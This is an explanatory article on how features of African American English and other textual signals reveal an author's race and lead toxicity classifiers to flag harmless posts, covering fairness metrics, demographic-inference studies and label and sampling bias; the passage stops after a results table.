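# Racial information in text and the harm it can cause in content moderation

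## What does it mean for a text to carry its author's race?

Racial information in text is any feature of a message that lets someone guess its author's race better than chance, whether or not the message mentions race. It matters for content moderation because many platforms and publishers use moderation classifiers, models that score posts for toxicity, hate or abuse so that software or staff can act on those with high scores. A classifier that learns to associate one group's way of writing with abuse will flag that group's harmless posts more often, even if its training data don't record anyone's race. Researchers have studied the problem mostly in the United States, and mostly for Black authors and African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many but not all Black Americans and by some other people. They usually compare it with Standard American English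 (SAE), the variety that US schools and media treat as the norm.

*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) pairs a sentence in African American English (AAE), "She at the library studying," with one in Standard American English (SAE), "She is at the library studying." The two sentences mean the same thing, and a moderator would have no reason to remove either. The AAE version leaves out "is", a pattern that linguists call copula absence. ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, a reference page from linguists at the University of Oregon, lists this pattern among the systematic features of the variety.

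A moderation classifier runs both posts through the same steps and gives each a score, usually between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it is likely to drive someone out of the discussion, and a score of 0.8 means that about eight readers in ten would see the comment that way. The site's operator then makes a policy choice by setting the threshold above which a score triggers an action. Discourse, which makes forum software, suggests a threshold of about 0.85 for warning writers before they post and has a separate setting for flagging posts. A reply on GitHub to a user of a similar model recommends starting at 0.7 and adjusting according to how many mistakes of each kind the user can tolerate.

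What this can do to a pair of harmless sentences is visible in an older test. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, gave Perspective the sentence "I saw him yesterday", which scored 6%. "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers understand as an equally inoffensive remark, scored 95%. Any threshold between those two numbers lets one sentence through and flags the other. The scores belong to a 2019 model, and the AAE sentence contains a word that counts as profanity in SAE, so the pair cannot separate a reaction to dialect from a reaction to swearing. (Perspective itself is about to disappear: according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes after 31 December 2026.)

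Ghimire's own, broader measurement covers 10,000 tweets in each variety. The mean toxicity score from toxic-bert, an open model, was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for SAE. Ghimire sorted the tweets with a dialect estimator, a model that gives the probability that a text is in AAE, but did not check which tweets were harmless. Some unknown part of the gap may therefore reflect real differences in toxicity between the two samples.

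### Author, target and topic

Racial information in text concerns the race of the author, which is easy to confuse with the race of the people a post is about or with words that name a race. A white author can write a hateful post about Black people in perfect SAE. A Black author can write about an afternoon at the library without attacking anyone or mentioning race, and the grammar may still hint at the author's race. A university's announcement of a lecture on Black history names a race but gives almost no clue to the race of its author.

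Classifiers can make mistakes because of words that name a group, even when dialect plays no part. When Ghimire entered "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady", toxic-bert returned 0.68. Replacing "Christian" with "Muslim" raised the score to 0.90. At a threshold of 0.7, only the sentence about the Muslim man counts as toxic, though the author is the same. Sap and colleagues point out that earlier research on bias in hate speech datasets had looked only at explicit mentions of identity like these. They showed that insensitivity to dialect can hurt a group that the text never names.

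Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, separate the possible triggers into neutral mentions of a minority, slurs and similar terms (including slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed), general swear words, and markers of AAE. In the dataset of tweets they studied, the correlation with a toxic label was only 0.04 for neutral mentions of a minority, compared with 0.26 for slurs and similar terms and 0.67 for swear words. These triggers need different remedies, because stopping a classifier from reacting to the word "Muslim" does not by itself stop it from reacting to a missing "is" in AAE.

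### What gives an author away

Linguists have described the grammatical signals best. AAE uses a habitual "be" for things that happen regularly, as in "I be tripping bruh", and "done" to mark an action as complete. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) matched tweets from 2013 with census data on the neighbourhoods where people sent them, to build one collection of tweets aligned with Black residents' language and one aligned with white residents'. Habitual "be" was about 12 times as common in the Black-aligned collection as in the white-aligned one, "done" about 9 times, and "gone" or "gon" as a marker of the future about 14 times.

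Spelling can be an even stronger signal, because people online often write as they speak. "Talmbout" (talking about) and "iont" (I don't) were each more than 800 times as probable in the language that the model tied to Black neighbourhoods as in the rest. Blodgett and colleagues tested 31 spellings of this kind, and 30 were more probable in that language. The exception was "brotha", which seems to have passed into general use. Other spellings, such as "dnt", are habits of particular online communities and don't reflect pronunciation.

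Vocabulary and topic can indicate an author's race even without dialect grammar, and they do so for white authors too. One of Ghimire's examples is a tweet that includes "Roll Tide Roll!!!", a cheer for the University of Alabama's football team. The dialect estimator gave it a 0.975 probability of being white-aligned. It gave the abbreviation "Smh" (shaking my head), on its own, a 0.90 probability of being AAE. A three-letter abbreviation can hardly have a dialect, so the estimator is better described as having learned which groups tend to use which words and write about which topics.

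In *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text*, Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2018) compared several of these signals on the same people. They asked Twitter users for their race in a survey and collected up to 3,200 tweets from each. They measured each signal by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen African American user above a randomly chosen user from the other groups, so guessing would score 0.5. Individual words scored 0.866, topics 0.840 and parts of speech 0.721. Surnames, matched to census figures on the racial make-up of each name, scored 0.634 and added information that the text alone did not supply. These results use a person's whole posting history, whereas a moderation classifier often has a single post. Even with the full history, Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar consider the predictions too weak to use on individuals.

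Emoji skin tone is a more deliberate signal. Since 2015 users have been able to give many emoji one of five skin tones. Robertson, Magdy and Goldwater (2018), in *Self-Representation on Twitter Using Emoji Skin Color Modifiers*, compared the profile photos of 4,099 users with the tones they chose and found that most people pick a tone close to their own skin. More than 80% of users in the two darkest groups had changed an emoji's tone at least once, and darker-skinned users did so more often than lighter-skinned ones. *Black or White but Never Neutral* (2021) treats choosing a tone as one of the ways people construct an identity online. But skin tone is only a rough guide to race, and a small number of tweets used a tone from the opposite end of the scale to the user's own.

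None of these features proves a particular author's race. Not all Black Americans speak AAE, and those who do may not use it in every setting. ORAAL's *What is African American Language?* describes a continuum of varieties whose speakers are hard to count, and notes that some people who are not African American take up its features. Many of the features are also not exclusive to AAE. Double negatives, as in "I ain't bothering nobody", occur in vernacular English across the country, and speakers of Irish and Caribbean English also use habitual "be". Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, warn that trolls and extremists adopt terms from other cultures to mock those cultures, and that someone could set up accounts to impersonate a group and discredit it.

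A construction can be very informative about an author's race and still be a poor basis for a judgment about one person. Suppose that a construction appears 12 times as often in posts by Black authors as in posts by white authors, and that white authors write nine posts for every one by a Black author. Black authors then write 10% of all posts and 57% of the posts that contain the construction, so anyone who takes it as proof that an author is Black will be wrong 43% of the time.

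Researchers disagree about what to call the varieties. Most studies use "Standard American English" (SAE), but Zhou and colleagues use "white-aligned English" because they object to calling any dialect "standard".

### Counting the mistakes

Whether a classifier treats groups unequally depends on the measure used. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that it wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of violating posts that it misses. The invented counts below describe 1,000 posts by Black authors and 1,000 by white authors, with 200 violating posts in each group.

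| | Black authors | White authors |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Acceptable, left up | 720 | 760 |
| Violating, flagged | 120 | 160 |
| Violating, missed | 80 | 40 |

The classifier flags 200 posts from each group, so the flag rate is 20% for both. This satisfies demographic parity, which requires a decision to be independent of group membership: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), where A is the group and Ŷ = 1 means a flag. But the classifier makes twice as many mistakes of both kinds on posts by Black authors. The false positive rate is 10% (80 out of 800) for Black authors and 5% for white authors, and the false negative rates are 40% and 20%.

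Equalised odds, the stricter test here, requires both error rates to match across groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines it as independence of the decision Ŷ from the group A given the true answer Y: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for both acceptable posts (y = 0) and violating posts (y = 1). Neither error rate matches across groups for the classifier in the table.

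The two criteria can also conflict in the other direction. If one group's posts broke the rules 20% of the time and another's 10%, a classifier that never made a mistake would satisfy equalised odds but violate demographic parity. This is one reason Hardt and colleagues prefer equalised odds. They also show that if the score is independent of the group given the true answer, every threshold satisfies equalised odds. Otherwise, moving a single threshold for everyone generally changes the size of the gap between the groups' error rates without closing it.

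Equalised odds also has a weakness, because measuring it requires knowing the correct label for each text. Ghimire plots false positive rates for AAE and SAE at every threshold, and the AAE rate is higher throughout, but the calculation assumes that all 20,000 tweets were benign. Under that assumption the false positive rate is the same as the flag rate, so the curves only establish a failure of demographic parity.

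### From information to harm

Garg and colleagues claim, roughly, that information about race in a post can lead to harm downstream even when no one labels the author's race or asks for it. They draw on *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech Recognition* (Huang, Xing and colleagues, 2020), which predicted authors' race from the text of tweets more accurately than a 50% baseline.

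A model can treat people differently by race even if race is left out of its data, because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, other features often redundantly encode a protected attribute. In moderation, those features are the words of the post. A post can still carry its author's race and pass through moderation untouched, because the information affects the outcome only if the classifier picks it up and lets it change the score, the score crosses a threshold, and a person or program acts on the result.

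When harm follows, it takes two forms. A platform may wrongly silence a group by hiding or removing its acceptable posts more often than other people's, or fail to protect the group by leaving up abuse aimed at it. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) connect the two in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, warning that a system that over-flags African American English (AAE) may discriminate against the people much of the abuse targets.

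Wrongful silencing can be measured by the false positive rate for posts grouped by author. Measuring failure to protect requires the false negative rate for posts grouped by target, because anyone may have written a missed attack on Black users. The table above groups posts by author, so its false negatives do not show who went unprotected.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that over-flagging and under-protection have a common cause: systems judge a message by its vocabulary and surface form instead of by what it does. They concede that the evidence for the two harms comes largely from different populations. Over-flagging is best documented for varieties of English, especially AAE, and under-protection for languages with little training data. When they tested five open systems in eleven languages, they found one system in which the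 same language fared worst on both counts. This is weak evidence that the harms usually fall on the same people, but their practical warning holds regardless. A platform that makes its classifier less sensitive so that it stops flagging a dialect also weakens the protection that the dialect's speakers receive.

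## How well can an author's race be predicted from text?

A model can often guess an author's race slightly better than chance from a single post, and much better from hundreds of posts. Its accuracy is hard to measure because researchers need to know each author's race, which Twitter doesn't record. They have used profile photos, census figures and surveys instead, and their results depend partly on which they chose.

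### Race labels from profile photos

Huang and colleagues combined published hate speech datasets into a corpus of 83,077 English tweets by 64,067 users. They ran each user's profile photo through Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, and sorted the users into Asian, Black, Latino and white. They then merged the first three categories into "non-white", partly because race is hard to infer accurately, which left the corpus 50.5% white. They did not infer race from the tweets because any difference in how a classifier treated the two groups might then only have reflected the words used to define them.

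To test whether text carried racial information, one study trained three logistic classifiers, simple models that add up weighted evidence for and against a category. The first used words and pairs of words, the second used the frequency of each part of speech, and the third used the mix of 20 topics that an algorithm had found in the tweets. The study trained them on 70% of the data and tested them on the rest. The classifier that used words and word pairs improved most on the 50% baseline, and age was easier to predict than race.

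Some of the improvement may come from recognising individual authors. Huang and colleagues split the data by tweet rather than by author, so one person's tweets could end up in both the training and the test data. The average user contributed only 1.3 tweets, which limits the problem, but a few prolific accounts could still matter.

The photo labels are also imperfect. Crowdworkers judged the race of 50 randomly chosen users in the English data from their photos, and the majority judgment matched Face++ for 90% of them. With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 79% to 96%, and the crowdworkers were also judging only appearance. Random labelling errors tend to hide differences between groups. If 10% of the people in each of two equal-sized groups are mislabelled as members of the other, the measured difference between the groups is 80% of the real one, because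 10% of the people in each labelled group belong to the other.

### The gap in error rates

Huang and colleagues used the same corpus to test four hate speech classifiers: a logistic regression, two neural networks (a CNN and an RNN) and BERT, a language model from Google that they trained further for the task. They compared groups with a measure called the equality difference. For false positives it is

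FPED = Σ_d |FPR_d − FPR|

where FPR_d is the false positive rate for group d and FPR is the rate for everyone.

With two groups, the equality difference is the gap between their false positive rates, whatever the sizes of the groups. Let a be the false positive rate for white authors, b the rate for non-white authors, and w the share of acceptable tweets that white authors wrote. The overall rate is then wa + (1 − w)b. The white rate differs from it by (1 − w)|a − b| and the non-white rate by w|a − b|, and these differences add up to |a − b|. The same holds for false negatives.

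| Classifier | False positive difference by race | False negative difference by race | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.920 |
| CNN | 0.029 | 0.007 | 0.927 |
| RNN | 0.063 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| BERT | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.581 |

(AUC here is for ranking hateful tweets above acceptable ones.)

The RNN flagged acceptable tweets from one group 6.3 percentage points more often than those from the other. The test set held roughly 3,900 acceptable tweets from each group, and in samples of that size chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 2 points. If the photo labels are wrong at random for a tenth of users, the real gap is closer to 8 points. The same classifier had a larger gap between younger and older authors, 11.8 points, than the racial gap.

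The formula takes absolute values, so it gives the same number whichever group the classifier over-flags. The results therefore can't show that the classifiers harmed non-white authors, let alone Black authors in particular. Garg and colleagues list these results next to studies that found more false positives on Black-aligned tweets, so a reader could easily assume that they show the same bias.

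BERT's small gap means little, because its AUC was barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and a classifier that flagged tweets at random would show no gap between groups. Huang and colleagues suggest that BERT did badly because it was trained on Wikipedia, whose long, formal articles are very unlike tweets.

### Two slurs that predicted white authors

Huang and colleagues also listed the words that revealed most about an author's race. Their list for white authors included the n-word, in the spelling that ends in "-a", and the b-word. This contradicted Davidson and colleagues, who had found both words more typical of Black-aligned tweets. Garg and colleagues think the result suggests that white authors were using the words as insults.

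That is possible, but the list is weak evidence for it. The "-a" spelling is the one people more often use in a friendly way, and other words on the list, such as "bro" and "damn", are at least as common in banter as in abuse. Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the tweets with these words carried a hate label, or who the words were aimed at.

The result may simply reflect how the tweets were collected. According to Garg and colleagues, harmful posts make up no more than 3% of Twitter, so builders of hate speech datasets often search for keywords and topics, or start with a random sample and add more tweets like the harmful ones in it. In Huang and colleagues' English corpus, 37% of tweets are labeled as hate speech. A corpus built this way can show who used certain words in the conversations its builders searched, but not how often each group uses those words in everyday life.

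The words that predicted non-white authors make this explanation more likely. They include "feminism", "blocked", "wadhwa" (a surname) and "freebsd" (an operating system). An operating system has no obvious connection to race. More plausibly, many of the non-white group's tweets came from a single online quarrel, or from a few people who posted a lot during it. If those tweets contained few slurs, slurs would predict white authors.

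Merging everyone who isn't white into one class could also reverse the pattern. Suppose that Black authors use a word in 3% of their tweets, white authors in 1%, and Asian and Latino authors in 0.2%. If Black authors write a fifth of the non-white group's tweets, the group's overall rate is 0.76%. The word would then predict a white author, even though Black authors use it three times as often as white authors. Huang and colleagues promised to publish the four original categories as well as the merged ones, so researchers could check this.

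Errors in the photo labels are a less convincing explanation. Random errors would shrink a difference without reversing it, so label errors could explain the reversal only if Face++ mislabeled mainly the people who use these words. A separate doubt is that Huang and colleagues don't describe how they decided which group each word was associated with. They ranked words by mutual information, which measures how strongly a word is associated with race but not which group uses it more.

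The slur result therefore remains unexplained, and I would not base an argument about white authors' behaviour on it. Davidson and colleagues' opposite result is also uncertain, because they inferred race with a dialect estimator that uses these same words as evidence.

### How a dialect estimator works

The estimator comes from Blodgett and colleagues, who built it without anyone labelling tweets as African American English (AAE). They matched tweets with census figures for block groups, areas that typically have 600 to 3,000 residents, and averaged these figures over each author's tweets. Someone who always tweets from an area that is 70% Black gets a value of 0.7 for Black, whatever their own race. To concentrate on casual conversation, they dropped tweets with links or several hashtags, and accounts with 1,000 or more followers. This left 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million people.

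From these tweets the model learns four vocabularies, which correspond to the Black, white, Hispanic and Asian shares of the population. It treats each tweet as a mixture of the four and starts by assuming that the mixture resembles the author's neighbourhood. In symbols,

θ_m ~ Dir(απ_u)

where θ_m is the mixture for message m, π_u holds the neighbourhood figures for its author u, and Dir is the Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random proportions. The number α controls how closely the mixture has to follow the neighbourhood. The model assigns every word to one of the vocabularies, based on how common the word is in that vocabulary and how much the neighbourhood and the rest of the tweet favour it. Then it updates the vocabularies to fit the new assignments and goes through all the words again, 300 times in total.

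A distinctive word can outweigh the author's location. If an author's neighbourhood is 5% Black, the odds that the first word of a tweet comes from the Black-aligned vocabulary start at 5 to 95. The word "iont" is about 931 times as probable in that vocabulary as in the rest, so it raises the odds to roughly 49 to 1, a probability of 98%. The model can therefore pick out AAE from authors in mostly white areas and SAE from authors in mostly Black ones.

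For their Black-aligned collection, Blodgett and colleagues kept users for whose language the model gave the Black vocabulary a probability of at least 80%, and the Hispanic and Asian vocabularies a combined probability below 5%. That gave them 830,000 tweets, compared with 7.3 million in the white-aligned collection. Users' scores correlated at about 0.8 with the Black share of their neighbourhoods, but the choice of α partly determines this correlation, so it is not independent proof of accuracy. The Asian category worked badly, with a correlation of only 0.29 and a vocabulary that filled up with Spanish and other foreign words.

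Blodgett and colleagues call the neighbourhood figures a rough proxy and warn that the link between race and AAE is imperfect. Other researchers have still used the scores as a stand-in for the author's race.

### Why it is circular to infer race from the text being classified

If the estimator sorts posts by the author's race and a moderation classifier then scores the same posts, both models use the same words. For example, if a swear word appears in 60 of 1,000 acceptable posts by Black authors and 40 of 1,000 by white authors, and the classifier flags those posts, the actual false positive rates are 6% for Black authors and 4% for white authors.

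Now suppose nobody knows who wrote the posts, and a crude estimator labels a post Black-aligned whenever it contains the swear word. The "Black" group has 100 posts, all of them flagged, and the "white" group has 1,900, none of them flagged. The measured gap is 100 percentage points instead of 2.

A real estimator weighs many words at once, so the distortion is smaller, but it arises in the same way. The method can also hide unfair treatment of Black authors who write in SAE. It puts them in the white group, so if the classifier over-flags them because of the topics they discuss, the comparison will not show it. Garg and colleagues add that an estimator trained on Twitter may have learned the same stereotypes as the classifier it is meant to check. They prefer dialect labels from human annotators, or methods that need no labels.

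The estimator is still suitable for sorting posts by dialect to test whether a classifier flags AAE more often than SAE, as long as the test controls for differences such as the amount of swearing. Presenting the result as a difference between Black and white people would be a mistake.

Researchers have continued to infer race from text, now using language models. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how language models choose posts to recommend, used two small open models to infer Twitter users' demographics from their profile descriptions and up to 20 posts. The audit accepted a label only if both models gave it, which happened about 79% of the time. This protects against one model's random mistakes but not against a stereotype that both models share. The same team's follow-up later that year, *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through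 Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026), uses survey answers instead and describes labels inferred from text as "noisy and potentially circular".

### Asking authors directly

Survey answers avoid the circularity because they don't depend on the text, but they are expensive to collect. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar used a survey to build a corpus of 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 people. Only 374 of them were Black and 3,184 were white, so estimates for Black authors are based on a small group. The researchers' best model reached an AUC of 0.884.

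That score depended on having many tweets from each person, because weak clues add up. Suppose a typical post by a Black author multiplies the odds that the author is Black by 1.2. One such post barely changes the estimate. If each post supplies independent evidence, ten posts multiply the odds by about 6, and thirty by more than 200. In practice people repeat themselves, so the gains are smaller.

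### What language models can infer from ordinary writing

The best recent test on single posts is Pagan and colleagues' follow-up study, which used 10,000 posts by 1,000 Americans who had stated their race in a survey. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the right race 79% of the time, but always answering "white" would have done just as well, because 79% of the authors were white. Claude correctly identified 96% of white authors, 17% of Black authors, 22% of Hispanic authors and almost none from the remaining groups.

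Pagan and colleagues conclude that Claude had essentially no ability to tell the non-white groups apart, but I think their figures leave room for a little more information than that. Claude mislabeled only 4% of white authors, so it was at least four times as likely to label a Black author Black as to label a white author Black. Even a real signal can fail to improve overall accuracy when one group is so much larger than the rest.

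Refusals make other models harder to assess. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to guess for 76% to 99% of posts, depending on the attribute, and accuracy on the remaining posts would mostly reflect the easy cases. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), GPT-4o identified students' first-language background from their essays with 75% to 87% accuracy, but those figures also exclude every essay for which the model answered "uncertain", and language background is only loosely related to race.

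Longer texts don't necessarily help. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Kimi K2.6, a large open model, could infer people's ethnicity from about 7,500 real conversations with chatbots. It scored 68.4 on F1, which here is roughly the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would have scored 25, and always naming the largest group would have scored 73.2. The test may understate the model's ability, because the researchers turned off its step-by-step reasoning to save computing time. The participants also came from 75 countries, so clues specific to American dialects would have helped with only some of them.

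In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether models infer a user's race from dialect alone. They used a language model to rewrite short questions about health, pay and the law in African American English (AAE), such as one beginning "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days," and a native speaker reviewed the results. They then asked models whether the user was Black, white or of unknown race. Llama 3.1 answered "Black" for 14.5% of the AAE questions and GPT-5.2 for 9.7%. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, both models answered "Black" about 99% of the time. When given earlier conversations with Black users, they did so less than 2% of the time. The low rates may partly reflect caution, since GPT-5.2 usually chose "unknown" when a question contained no clue.

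*Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more impressive result from testing GPT-5 on 263 users of X (formerly Twitter). GPT-5 predicted race with 69% accuracy from usernames and display names alone, 72% with the profile description added, 77% with one tweet as well and 80% with three tweets. With a profile photo too, accuracy reached 85%, though the researchers had to switch to GPT-4o for that step.

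The 80% is close to Claude's 79%, but always answering "white" would have been right for only 34% of the users in this sample, so the model clearly found information about race. Most of that information came from the names, and the first tweet added only five points. The sample was also unusually easy because Yang and colleagues left out anyone whose race was unclear. They based their labels mainly on selfies but partly on what users had written, which brings back some of the circularity.

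Race can be predicted from names without any other text. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared language models' guesses with the race that voters in Florida and North Carolina reported when they registered. The best accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 68.2% for a standard method that combines surnames with neighbourhoods. A moderation system that receives the author's display name along with the post may therefore have far more racial information than one that receives only the post.

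A model can treat dialects differently even when it fails to identify an author's race. OLMo 2, the third model that Tonneau and colleagues tested, never identified the writer of an AAE question as Black. Yet its answers changed more between the AAE and SAE versions than those of either other model, by 4% to 8% depending on the subject. A moderation classifier could likewise penalise AAE without any internal prediction of the author's race.

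## How can a label about content teach a classifier to penalise a group?

Developers usually train a moderation classifier on posts that people have labelled as offensive or acceptable. If annotators mark harmless posts in AAE as offensive more often than other harmless posts, the features of AAE help to predict the labels, and training raises the scores of posts that contain them. This effect only requires the labels to correlate with dialect, which can happen even when the annotators make no mistakes.

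### From labels to scores

Training changes a classifier's internal weights until its scores fit the labels as closely as possible. The usual measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single post is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where p is the score and y is 1 if annotators labelled the post offensive and 0 if they did not. Now take a set of posts that the classifier has no means of telling apart, and let q be the share that annotators labelled offensive. The average loss on the set is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = q. The best score for these posts is therefore the share that annotators labelled offensive, whether or not the annotators were right.

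Suppose that half of all posts are in AAE, and that 10% of the posts in each half are truly offensive. Annotators recognise all the offensive posts, but they also wrongly mark 15% of the harmless AAE posts and 3% of the other harmless posts. The shares labelled offensive are then

AAE: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.235

Other: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.127

If dialect is the only useful evidence a classifier has, giving every post the average of the two rates, 0.181, results in an average loss of 0.473. Scoring AAE posts at 0.235 and the rest at 0.127 reduces the loss to 0.463. The improvement is only 2%, but training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss even by small amounts. Features such as a missing "is" or the spelling "iont" can each account for part of the difference in scores.

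Real posts contain other evidence too. If dialect and the other words are independent given the label, Bayes' rule lets the classifier add the two kinds of evidence together:

log-odds(offensive label) = log-odds given dialect + log [P(words | offensive label) / P(words | acceptable label)]

The first term is −1.18 for AAE posts and −1.93 for the others. Writing in AAE therefore adds about 0.75 to any post's log-odds, which multiplies its odds by 2.1.

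For most posts the addition has no visible effect. A remark about the library might use words that are a fifth as common in posts labelled offensive as in posts labelled acceptable. The remark would score 0.06 in AAE and 0.03 otherwise, and no platform would remove either version. But the addition can change the outcome for borderline posts. If a post's other words are 4.2 times as common in posts labelled offensive, it scores 0.56 in AAE and 0.38 otherwise, so a platform with a threshold of 0.5 removes only the AAE version. With correct labels and the same evidence from the other words, both versions would score 0.32 and stay up.

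A higher threshold doesn't remove the difference. At a threshold of 0.5, the platform removes an AAE post once its other words are 3.3 times as common in posts labelled offensive as in posts that aren't. For non-AAE posts, the figure is 6.9. At a threshold of 0.8, the figures are 13 and 27.5.

The independence assumption is a simplification, because some words mean different things in different dialects. With enough well-labelled training data, a neural network could learn that "his ass" often just means "him" in AAE. If the data were badly labelled, it could instead learn that certain words are worse in AAE than elsewhere, which would make the gap larger than in the example.

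Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the problem, because developers usually test a classifier on posts that the same annotators labelled. When the classifier flags a harmless AAE post that the annotators marked as offensive, the flag counts as correct, so penalising AAE improves its test score.

### Why labels correlate with dialect

The invented example contains only label bias, which is systematic error in the annotators' judgments. Some of this error comes from misunderstanding. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), an annotator of toxic language rated their confidence at 2 out of 5 because "many African American English I found hard to understand accurately". Another annotator, who worked with detailed criteria, felt that dialect was no obstacle because any phrase that some people see as aggressive would count as aggressive, whatever the writer meant. That annotator could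 apply the criteria perfectly and still label friendly posts as aggressive.

Label bias can come from the annotation guidelines as well as from the annotators. According to *Duluth at SemEval-2019 Task 6* (2020), the guidelines for OffensEval, a competition in detecting offensive tweets, count all profanity as offensive. Annotators applied this rule inconsistently. They accepted some tweets that used swear words for emphasis, but labelled harmless tweets such as "Ouch!" and "Dont believe the hype." as offensive. Correct labels would eliminate label bias, but where the guidelines cause it, more careful annotation would not help unless the guidelines were rewritten.

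Sampling can produce the same correlation even when every label is correct. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 random posts, of which 100 are in AAE, and adds 1,000 posts from a keyword search, of which 500 are in AAE because the keywords are more common in that dialect. The offensive share is the same for AAE and other posts, at 3% of the random sample and 60% of the search results. The combined dataset has 303 offensive posts among 600 in AAE (51%) and 327 among the 1,400 others (23%). Posts in AAE are more than twice as likely to be offensive in this dataset, although dialect made no difference within either sample.

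If the classifier's input includes the keyword, the classifier can rely on it instead of dialect. If the researcher chose posts by something outside the text, such as the accounts that sent them, features of AAE may be the best substitute available in the text. Better labels would not help, because the labels were already correct. For that reason, Garg and colleagues treat this as a separate source of bias, and they warn that methods for finding more toxic posts can link harmless features of language to the toxic label.

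Traces of the sampling are easy to find in real datasets. Sap and colleagues examined a dataset whose creators began by searching Twitter for terms from HateBase, an online list of hate speech vocabulary. A simple classifier trained on it treated "charlie", "bird" and "yankees" as signs that a tweet was acceptable. These words are on the HateBase list but are usually harmless, so the search had collected many harmless tweets containing them. In another widely used dataset, one user wrote 99% of the racist tweets and two users wrote 70% of the sexist ones, so a classifier could do well by recognising how three people write.

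A shortage of AAE in the training data is another possible cause. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) suggests that training sets are limited and that the AAE expressions in them tend to appear in toxic posts. Scarcity alone would produce errors in both directions, because a classifier with few examples of an expression might judge it too leniently or too harshly. Scarcity leads to a penalty when AAE and SAE use the same word differently. The classifier then weights the word according to its use in SAE, where it may usually be an insult.

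Sabadin and colleagues cite results from HateCheck, a set of test sentences published in 2021. Four classifiers handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but got only about 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs right. Sabadin and colleagues attribute this gap to training data that included plenty of friendly swearing but very little friendly use of slurs. They doubt that the quantity of data is the whole problem, since AAE is a variety of English, the best-resourced language in the field. If there is a true shortage, adding well-labelled AAE posts would help, while relabelling existing posts would do little.

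Finally, the groups' posts might break the rules at different rates. If 15% of AAE posts and 10% of other posts broke them, a classifier trained on perfectly accurate labels would still add 0.46 to the log-odds of every AAE post, including the harmless ones. Whether such a difference exists depends heavily on the rules, because a rule against all profanity will catch more posts in any community that swears casually. Sap and colleagues assume that tweets are equally toxic on average across dialects, but acknowledge that testing this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms.

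### What the datasets and classifiers showed in 2019

Sap and colleagues' study is the best-known evidence that this mechanism occurs in practice. It mainly covered two datasets of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. Davidson and other researchers published the first in 2017, with 24,783 tweets labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "none". Founta and others published the second in 2018, with 99,996 tweets labelled "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or "none". Sap and colleagues used Blodgett and colleagues' dialect estimator to calculate the probability that each tweet was in AAE, then correlated that probability with each label.

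The correlation with AAE was 0.42 for "offensive" in the Davidson dataset and 0.36 for "abusive" in the Founta dataset. It was negative for "none" in both (−0.41 and −0.31). The correlation was much weaker for the most serious labels, at −0.06 for "hate speech" and 0.14 for "hateful".

To check whether one word was responsible, Sap and colleagues removed the tweets containing each word in turn and recalculated the correlations. Almost all of them remained. The exception was the correlation with the "hateful" label in the Founta dataset, which dropped from 0.14 to 0.05 when tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final "-a" were removed. In a simple classifier trained on that dataset, the singular and plural of this word were the two strongest signs of hate. Removing words one at a time cannot rule out that a group of swear words together produces the other correlations.

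They then trained a neural network on each dataset and measured how often it gave a tweet the "offensive" or "abusive" label when the annotators had chosen another one. They also ran each network on two other Twitter collections and reported the average probability it gave to the "offensive" or "abusive" label. These were Blodgett and colleagues' large collection, sorted by estimated dialect, and Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar's collection, whose users had stated their race in a survey.

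| | Davidson: AAE or Black authors | Davidson: white-aligned or white authors | Founta: AAE or Black authors | Founta: white-aligned or white authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled, by dialect | 46.3% | 9.0% | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Average probability, by dialect | 38.7% | 18.5% | 24.6% | 11.4% |
| Average probability, by stated race | 20.0% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 7.4% |

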